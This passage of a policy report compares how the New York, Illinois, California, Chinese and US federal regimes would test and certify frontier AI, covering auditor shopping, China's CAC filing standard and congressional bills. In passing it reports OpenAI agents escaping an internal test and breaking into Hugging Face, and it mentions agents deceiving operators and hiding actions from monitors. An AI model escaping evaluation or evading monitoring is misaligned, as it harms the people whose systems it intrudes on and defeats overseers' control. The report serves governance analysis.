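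A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the office reports to the department's superintendent and can adopt rules to implement the act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office also shares enforcement with the state attorney general and can accept federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to the state's. It probably could not use its rule-making power to impose audits that legislators left out. But its parent department is used to examining reluctant companies, which is more relevant experience than an emergency agency has.

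The White House accord of September 29, 2026, also relies on private auditors, whom the six companies have agreed to hire by the end of the year. No official approves these auditors, and each company decides what its auditor may see. A company that lied about the results might still break the law in California and Illinois, which prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The accord probably cannot replace the Illinois audit, because the state accepts only federal rules that require an audit, and companies can abandon a voluntary promise. But the same audit firms may do both jobs, and those hired this winter will have a year's experience by the time the Illinois requirement begins.

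| | Who recognises the checker | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may see | What a pass is worth in law | Who can revoke recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA delegation | The FAA | The manufacturer; the FAA approves new delegates | The manufacturer's tests and calculations | Counts as a finding for the FAA | The FAA |
| California | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the contract allows | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit | The same agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants |
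| Illinois | Nobody | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Satisfies the duty to be audited | Nobody |
| New York | Nobody, as no audit is required | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord | Nobody | The company | Whatever the company allows | Nothing | Nobody |

### What private auditors can offer

Private firms can pay salaries that CAISI cannot, and they can hire within weeks, whereas California's deadline for opening a registry is 2029. Firms can also specialise, so that one tests whether AI systems help with biological weapons and another tests whether they try to evade monitoring. A specialist with several clients sees problems that no single developer would. An outside auditor also avoids the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement, because its staff do not depend on the developer's managers for promotion.

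Competition is a more doubtful advantage. It makes firms better at whatever their clients want, and a developer that has to be audited may just want to pass cheaply and without publicity. Competition would improve the tests only if someone whose opinion matters to the developer, such as an insurer, a large customer or a court, could tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one. Illinois helps a little by requiring each published report to describe the auditor's methods, but in California the developer can keep a bad report private.

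### Shopping for a lenient auditor

When audit reports are private, a developer can easily shop for a favorable one. Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each of three auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of missing it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20 percent chance of getting an undeserved pass. If it can hire all three and show only the best report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

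In Illinois a developer must publish the report once it receives it, so it would have to shop for a lenient auditor more discreetly. It could still sound out several firms before signing a contract, or replace a strict one the following year. The market is also very small. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor with four equal clients could lose a quarter of its income over a harsh report. California's agency could address this in its criteria, for example by limiting how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer.

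The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories then polluted less.

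None of the new AI arrangements includes any of these changes. The first two would be easy to copy, since a state could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its act. Repeating the measurements is harder with AI than with a chimney, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability.

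Private certification also requires a supervisor with technical staff. The FAA lost track of MCAS even though it employed aerospace engineers and had worked with Boeing for decades. The Illinois emergency agency, which plans for floods and tornadoes, will receive AI audit reports with passages blacked out. If the auditor has misunderstood the model, the agency is unlikely to notice.

### A market for regulators

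In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of private firms. They argue that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies left to regulate themselves lack accountability. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every developer must choose one of these regulators and buy its services. The regulators write the detailed requirements and compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goals. The government checks their results and can take away a licence.

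The 2025 draft of SB 813 was quite similar to this, but it did not require developers to buy. The enacted law still provides for designating private bodies but sets no outcomes for them to achieve.

Hadfield and Clark's answer to auditor shopping is that a lenient regulator would miss its targets and lose its licence. This could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. It works badly for catastrophes, which will hopefully be very rare. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1 percent chance of disaster per year, and a careless regulator lets the risk rise to 5 percent. A regulator that meets the target has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. The careless regulator still has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰), so it would probably keep its licence for the decade.

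How the government rewards private regulators also affects how well they test. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of such regulators and warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave just well enough to pass, so the regulators would catch little and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward if they miss something they should have found.

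If private auditors certify AI systems, the government needs a way to discover what they miss, preferably before it causes an accident. It could plant a known flaw in a test model, give the model to every licensed firm and see which firms find the flaw. CAISI or UK AISI could prepare such a model, but an office that only keeps a register of auditors could not.

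## What happens when approval before release is mandatory?

American, British and EU rules ordinarily let developers release a frontier model without government permission. In China, a company must satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before opening a chatbot to the public. By the end of October 2026, the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services.

### Why the internet regulator leads

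The requirement comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven bodies issued the measures: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The CAC led the group. It adopted the measures at one of its own meetings with the consent of the other six, according to the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023).

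The CAC polices online content and is also the office of the Communist Party's central commission on cyberspace. Since 2022 it had run a register of recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a video app shows next. Article 9 of the measures makes a chatbot's provider responsible as a producer of online content. Once the government saw chatbots as a source of online content, the CAC was the obvious agency to check them.

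Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Pi, Li and Singh (2026) write in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice this means every AI service open to the public. Article 2 exempts research and internal use.

The measures do not explicitly require a company to have a licence. They refer to the 2022 rules, which let a company file up to ten working days after launching. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether filing amounted to seeking approval, as the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise recounts in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many firms only had to register, while Matt Sheehan thought officials were withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

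Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and found that officials could keep a model offline. Pi and colleagues agree and call the system pre-market approval. They find no explicit legal basis for the testing stage, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first."

### From self-assessment to a filing number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot.

1. *The company files its algorithm* in the older register, which is largely a formality.
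2. *The company tests the chatbot* against a national standard. It writes a security report and attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. *The provincial CAC office examines the chatbot* through test accounts that the company sets up. Some lawyers said that outside contractors do this work. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and tries again.
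4. *The national CAC reviews the file*, which the province passes upward, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provinces test models themselves or just forward the papers.
5. *The CAC publishes the service* with a filing number, which the company must display in its app or on its product page.

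A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model has a shorter route and registers with the local office.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not formally reject AI models. A company whose model falls short revises it and resubmits it. Without a formal refusal, the company has little to appeal against. Because the CAC publishes only its approvals, outsiders cannot tell how many models it has kept off the market, or why.

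Companies in China that don't file their models risk fines and removal from the market, and some app stores now require a filing number before they list an app. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against unfiled models and other abuses. Officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*.

### More filings and shorter waits

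The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted only 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It has since risen to 1,245, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which cautions that these figures do not count models or companies. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which contains the latest count, also lists 955 apps and functions registered by the shorter route.

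Filings sped up during the enforcement campaign. The CAC accepted about 30 services a month from January to April 2026 and about 63 a month over the next six months. The campaign probably pushed some companies to apply, though the market was also growing.

Waiting times are harder to establish. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the average filing time there had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, estimates three to six months for a full filing. Apple may have waited more than a year. The filing for its iPhone AI features was completed on July 8, 2026, etnet (2026) reported, and the filing number contains the digits 20250616, which may be the application date.

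Beijing's officials also announced that the city had filed 216 models, more than any other city. Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, according to Pi and colleagues. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a local office to avoid adding a slow, difficult test if it wins praise for the number and speed of its filings.

### Thirty-one risks

The test is in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard has applied since November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommendation, and both appendices are "for reference", but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark companies have to meet in practice.

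The company writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. People then check the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software checks another sample of the same size. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 listed risks.

The company also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample of 300 from each set, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

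The table groups the risks and shows the minimum number of questions the standard's method allows for each group. The company can divide the other 870 questions as it likes.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
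| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control | 0 | 0 |

Much of this would be familiar elsewhere, since European regulators also worry about discrimination and privacy. But nearly all of it concerns whether an answer is acceptable to read, which a content regulator knows how to judge. The standard does call for companies to audit their code, look for hidden backdoors and block malicious inputs. These steps help secure the model, but they don't measure how useful it could be to an attacker.

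Plover, the imagined model that can break into a water company, could therefore pass. If it produced a working attack, an examiner might object under the catch-all category for content that other laws prohibit, but nothing requires anyone to ask it for one.

The list of drafters helps explain the gap. It includes Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no specialist institute for biology or weapons.

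The CAC's priorities also affect what happens after release. A 2025 guide for AI emergencies puts a serious breach of socialist core values in the same class as a large data leak, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

Other Chinese bodies study the dangers missing from the filing standard. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory has tested models against it. In September 2025 the committee that manages the filing standard issued a broader governance framework that also discusses loss of control. Neither document makes a filing depend on passing tests for these dangers.

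*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the filing system gives China a foundation for handling more severe threats. The system does give regulators access to models and the power to reject them, but adding a biological category would not be enough. Suppose the standard listed biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with 50 of the 2,000 questions. A model that gave expert help on all 50 and answered everything else properly would score 97.5 percent. A dangerous capability therefore needs its own limit, even though an average makes sense for rude or biased answers.

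Companies also write their own test questions, and the standard suggests using them to improve the model before testing it again. Provincial examiners can ask other questions, which is a real safeguard, but examiners who can recognise a forbidden political opinion may not be able to tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work.

### What the other ministries do

The measures tell each ministry to supervise AI within its own field, but Bit Wise found that the CAC alone enforced the filing rules. The others have influence at different points:

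- The *Ministry of Public Security* can punish violations of public order. The April 2023 draft of the measures referred to an older security assessment that involved the police, but the CAC's own process soon replaced it.
- The *industry ministry* licenses phones. Its records for several iPhones now show the filing numbers of the AI services they carry. In August 2025 it also led a draft on ethics reviews, which would require a second expert review for research on highly autonomous decision systems.
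- The *science ministry* helps control technology exports. In October 2026 it and the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*.
- The *planning commission* joined the CAC and the industry ministry in issuing opinions on AI agents. These tell regulators in sensitive sectors to use filing, testing and recalls, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

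Chinese ministries seldom argue in public, so it is hard to tell whether the police fought to keep this work or gladly gave it up to the CAC. But the CAC's authority is still growing. Its rules on AI that imitates a human personality took effect in July 2026 and require providers to watch for users who become dependent, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

A general AI law could redistribute these powers. It has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) was published in October. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes that in July the planning commission called for faster work on the law.

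### Could frontier models be approved like drugs?

Outside China, people who want mandatory approval usually cite drug approval as the model. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying that system, in which a licence depends on required experiments, would suit frontier AI badly. They add that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules might overcome some of the difficulties.

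One difficulty is defining the product. A drug company applies to sell a particular molecule at a particular dose for a particular illness, and the molecule stays the same after approval. An AI developer can update a model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Several companies may also share the work, making it unclear which should apply.

China approves the service rather than the model. Companies must report changes to their filings within ten working days and repeat their own tests after important updates. But Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek had only two entries in the algorithm register by November 2025, although it had released more than two models. A filing may therefore contain little information about the version a person is using.

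Drug approval also relies on trials. Researchers give the drug to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then count who recovers and who falls ill. Testers can give a model thousands of hacking tasks, but they cannot run a trial of a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable odds on them. The harm could also spread to people who never used the model, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient. China has largely avoided the testing problem by checking for things an examiner can see in a model's answers.

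Finally, the agency must be able to refuse approval. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, would not clear the sedative thalidomide and kept asking its American distributor for more evidence. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Her doubts mattered because the company could not sell the drug without the FDA's clearance. The CAC has comparable power over chatbots, but CAISI does not, and Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing under its testing section.

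Supporters of approval think governments can work on these gaps. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that only the largest AI projects should need approval, once before large-scale training and again before release. It also sets out what governments should do first, because approval could fail if it were introduced before reliable tests existed. It cites the more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by May 2024 as evidence that regulators can handle AI. However, most of those devices do one medical job, so the FDA could check whether they did it well.

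Approval before training addresses a danger that China's filing system misses, because that system applies only when a company offers a service to the public. Such a rule would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. To cover such tests, a regulator would have to inspect how developers use their own models, which is more like supervising a laboratory than approving a drug.

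China's experience slightly eases the worry that licensing favours large companies. In its algorithm register, 76 percent of organisations have only one entry, and these are probably small. But registering an algorithm there is mostly paperwork, and a serious test of a frontier model would cost far more.

China has shown that a government can make approval compulsory for more than a thousand AI services without stopping the industry. It did so with a test that usually takes months at most and that ordinary officials can mark. For frontier models, cyber capabilities are the most likely place to start, because testers can check whether an attack worked. Refusing a model on the grounds that it might one day escape control would be much harder to defend, at least until testers agree on what counts as a failing result.

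## Where would bills in the US Congress put mandatory testing?

Members of Congress have not agreed on which agency should test AI systems, whereas China gave chatbot testing to the agency that already policed online content. Congressional bills and proposals would give the work to the NSA, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, NIST or an entirely new body. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

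### The NSA tests, Commerce writes the rules

The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write rules for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each such model, and to any substantially modified version, before releasing it. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon.

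The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline.

This rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also means that an overworked NSA would clear models by falling behind. American drug law had a similar rule in 1960, when an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or asked for more time. Each time FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the thalidomide application incomplete, the 60 days restarted. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. An NSA reviewer would have only one extension, and so less room to delay a decision this way, unless Commerce's rules started the review period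 only once the application was complete.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument for having the NSA run the cyber tests. The NSA would presumably need to borrow specialists from other agencies for the biological tests.

### Commerce licenses the checkers and can stop a model

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

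- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a verifier that the under secretary has licensed.

The licensed verifier would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor, who only checks whether a company kept its own promises. Under the bill, the verifier must judge whether the safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about estimating such risks apply here too, so two honest verifiers could reach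 very different conclusions about the same model.

The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had passed turned out to be too dangerous. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Verifiers would therefore have much more to fear from the under secretary than from the courts, so the under secretary would need enough technical staff to notice their mistakes.

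Under the bill, developers could release models without prior approval, but the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison.

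The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was private and relied on export law. Under the bill, he would have had to send Congress his reasons within three days and publish any final order. But a secretary could still claim different grounds, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service would use the model. The secretary could also issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, and would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

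A separate Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI receives now but less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported. Even $100 million would only be a ceiling, because Congress must appropriate the money separately each year.

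A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close or remake CAISI. But Roll Call's account mentions no new duty on developers, so CAISI would probably still need their consent to test their systems.

### Energy tests, Homeland Security shuts down

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including code, training data and model weights. The amount of computing used would determine which systems the bill covers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

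Anyone who released an advanced system without taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark, and its text does not require the developer to wait for the results before release. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing. The programme would end after seven years.

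The bill therefore treats testing as an experiment, so that Congress can learn what the tests detect before deciding whether a bad result should block a release. Waiting is sensible if dangerous models are still some years away, but hard to defend if they are already here. Collecting weights from many developers would also give thieves a new target, since anyone who stole the weights could run the models without safeguards.

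The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would not require testing before release. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would instead require companies to be able to shut their systems down. By default, this would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

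The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the department must first determine that an incident has occurred. A system that hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism would qualify, even if no disaster resulted. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

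That exclusion might have led to a dispute in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was part of structured testing, and Homeland Security could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

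| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | NSA | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Energy Department | None | CAISI |
| Who decides on a model | NSA, under Commerce's rules | Commerce secretary | Nobody | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Nobody |
| What triggers action | A planned release or substantial modification | Imminent catastrophic risk | A planned release | An incident outside testing | – |
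| Deadline | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None for a test | None for an order | – |
| If the government is late | The developer may release | The model stays on sale, or the order lapses | The developer may release | The system keeps running | – |
| Money | None reported | None in the sponsors' summary | None named | None named | $20 million a year authorised |
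| Status in early December 2026 | In two House committees | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it | In the Senate Commerce Committee | In committee | Approved by House Science |

### Plover under three bills

Suppose Plover, the imagined model that can break into a water company's control system, comes from a very large developer and is covered by all three bills that involve testing by someone other than the developer. The developer wants to release it in March.

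Under the American AI Security Act, the developer submits Plover on March 1. The NSA finds the problem within 30 days and recommends stronger safeguards, and the developer can't release Plover until it adds them. If the NSA is too busy to finish before its extension runs out at the end of April, the developer may release Plover unchanged.

Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the developer gives the Energy Department the code and weights it requests. The department's examiners find the same problem and describe it in their report. On a plain reading of the bill, the developer has met its obligations and may release Plover the next morning. The department could argue that "participation" includes waiting for the report, but even then a bad report would not block the release.

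Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes a summary of its own risk assessment and may release Plover at once. If its verifier decides that Plover poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Plover then stays on sale unless the secretary suspends it, and he may doubt that an attack on one town's water would seriously injure more than 50 people.

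The NSA's review would stop Plover by default if the agency finished on time, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a cabinet member would have to decide to act against an American company to stop it. The NSA would also delay more models that are harmless, since every model would have to wait for its review.

### Standards, a new agency and a laboratory

Some Democrats want to begin with NIST. In July 2026, Mark Warner of Virginia released a framework that includes the SAFE AI Act, which would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also prohibit software designed to get around AI safety controls.

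Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October. Under the framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would examine the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test whether a model can help design a weapon, while private testers could test whether an agent can deceive its operators and escape. This split resembles how the TRAINS taskforce divides testing by hazard. The framework does not yet specify who would enforce the standards.

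The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. Most other bills would let development continue while the government prepares. The pause would give companies a strong reason to want the agency soon, though opponents of AI might prefer that it never open.

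The ban's definition could also cause problems. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) quotes a summary that describes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents have already gained such unauthorised access, so the ban could cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough.

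The ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would investigate major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them but could not regulate AI developers or anyone else. The National Transportation Safety Board has a similar role, but it is outside the department that writes the transport rules. A board inside CISA might have to report that CISA's own advice had failed.

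The other is a national AI laboratory that Commerce would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such a laboratory could avoid federal hiring rules. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. A small version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the plan cites the Software Engineering Institute, a defence laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

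CAISI, a small office, would oversee the laboratory and gain access to many more examiners. But similar laboratories have recently taken about 18 months to set up. Under the plan, the laboratory would also support American AI exports, so its testers would have the same dual mandate as their sponsor.

### How committees influence the choice of agency

The Speaker of the House sends each bill to the committees responsible for its subject. A committee's chair can usually decide whether the bill gets a vote, and its members later question the agency that carries it out. Legislators therefore have a reason to choose an agency that their own committee oversees.

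Several of the bills fit this pattern. The House Science Committee oversees NIST and approved the bill on CAISI. The House Homeland Security Committee promoted the ROOT CAUSE Act alongside three other bills, and all four would give work to Homeland Security or CISA. Gottheimer, who chose the NSA, sits on the House Intelligence Committee. Warner is an exception, because he may soon chair the Senate Intelligence Committee but chose NIST. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also fits poorly, since it would empower the Energy Department but went to the Senate Commerce Committee. On that committee, Cantwell favours NIST, and the chairman, Ted Cruz, has suggested a role for "independent judges".

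A bill that involves two agencies usually needs the cooperation of two committees. The American AI Security Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan began in June with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and made it responsible for certifying the private verifiers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They later introduced the rules on frontier models separately, with the new under secretary licensing the verifiers. Separate bills are easier to pass, but Congress could now create the under secretary or strengthen CAISI without doing both.

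A select committee on AI could bring these subjects together. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some members due to lead committees have since lobbied against a select committee, which could take subjects away from theirs. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

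The committee leaders have a reasonable argument, since they and their staff already know the agencies. A select committee would have to learn about export controls, intelligence and standards at once. But without one, the job of testing AI may go to whichever agency's committee acts first.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, which makes it more likely that NIST will get a role in setting standards.

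Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they have now. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and his June order kept testing voluntary. He might accept a milder bill, since his Commerce Department has taken two models off the market.

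The elections are weak evidence about what voters want from AI testing. In one exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so some of those polled may have been worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on whether the NSA should test AI.

### Which state laws would survive?

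The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the organisations that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's register of auditors might survive because it regulates auditors instead of developers, but those auditors would have fewer state rules to audit against.

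Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, defended it as a uniform standard "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A company that has to report one incident to several states in different formats would prefer a single standard. But Illinois already accepts equivalent federal rules that require independent audits, so states can reduce this burden without Congress overriding them.

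States could also lose their rules up to a year before the federal ones applied, because the section on state laws has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. States might argue that the bill bars only "new" obligations and that their laws are older, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The equivalent section in the July bill has no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it "net-negative as written". An expiry date would at least make Congress check whether the federal rules worked.

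Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

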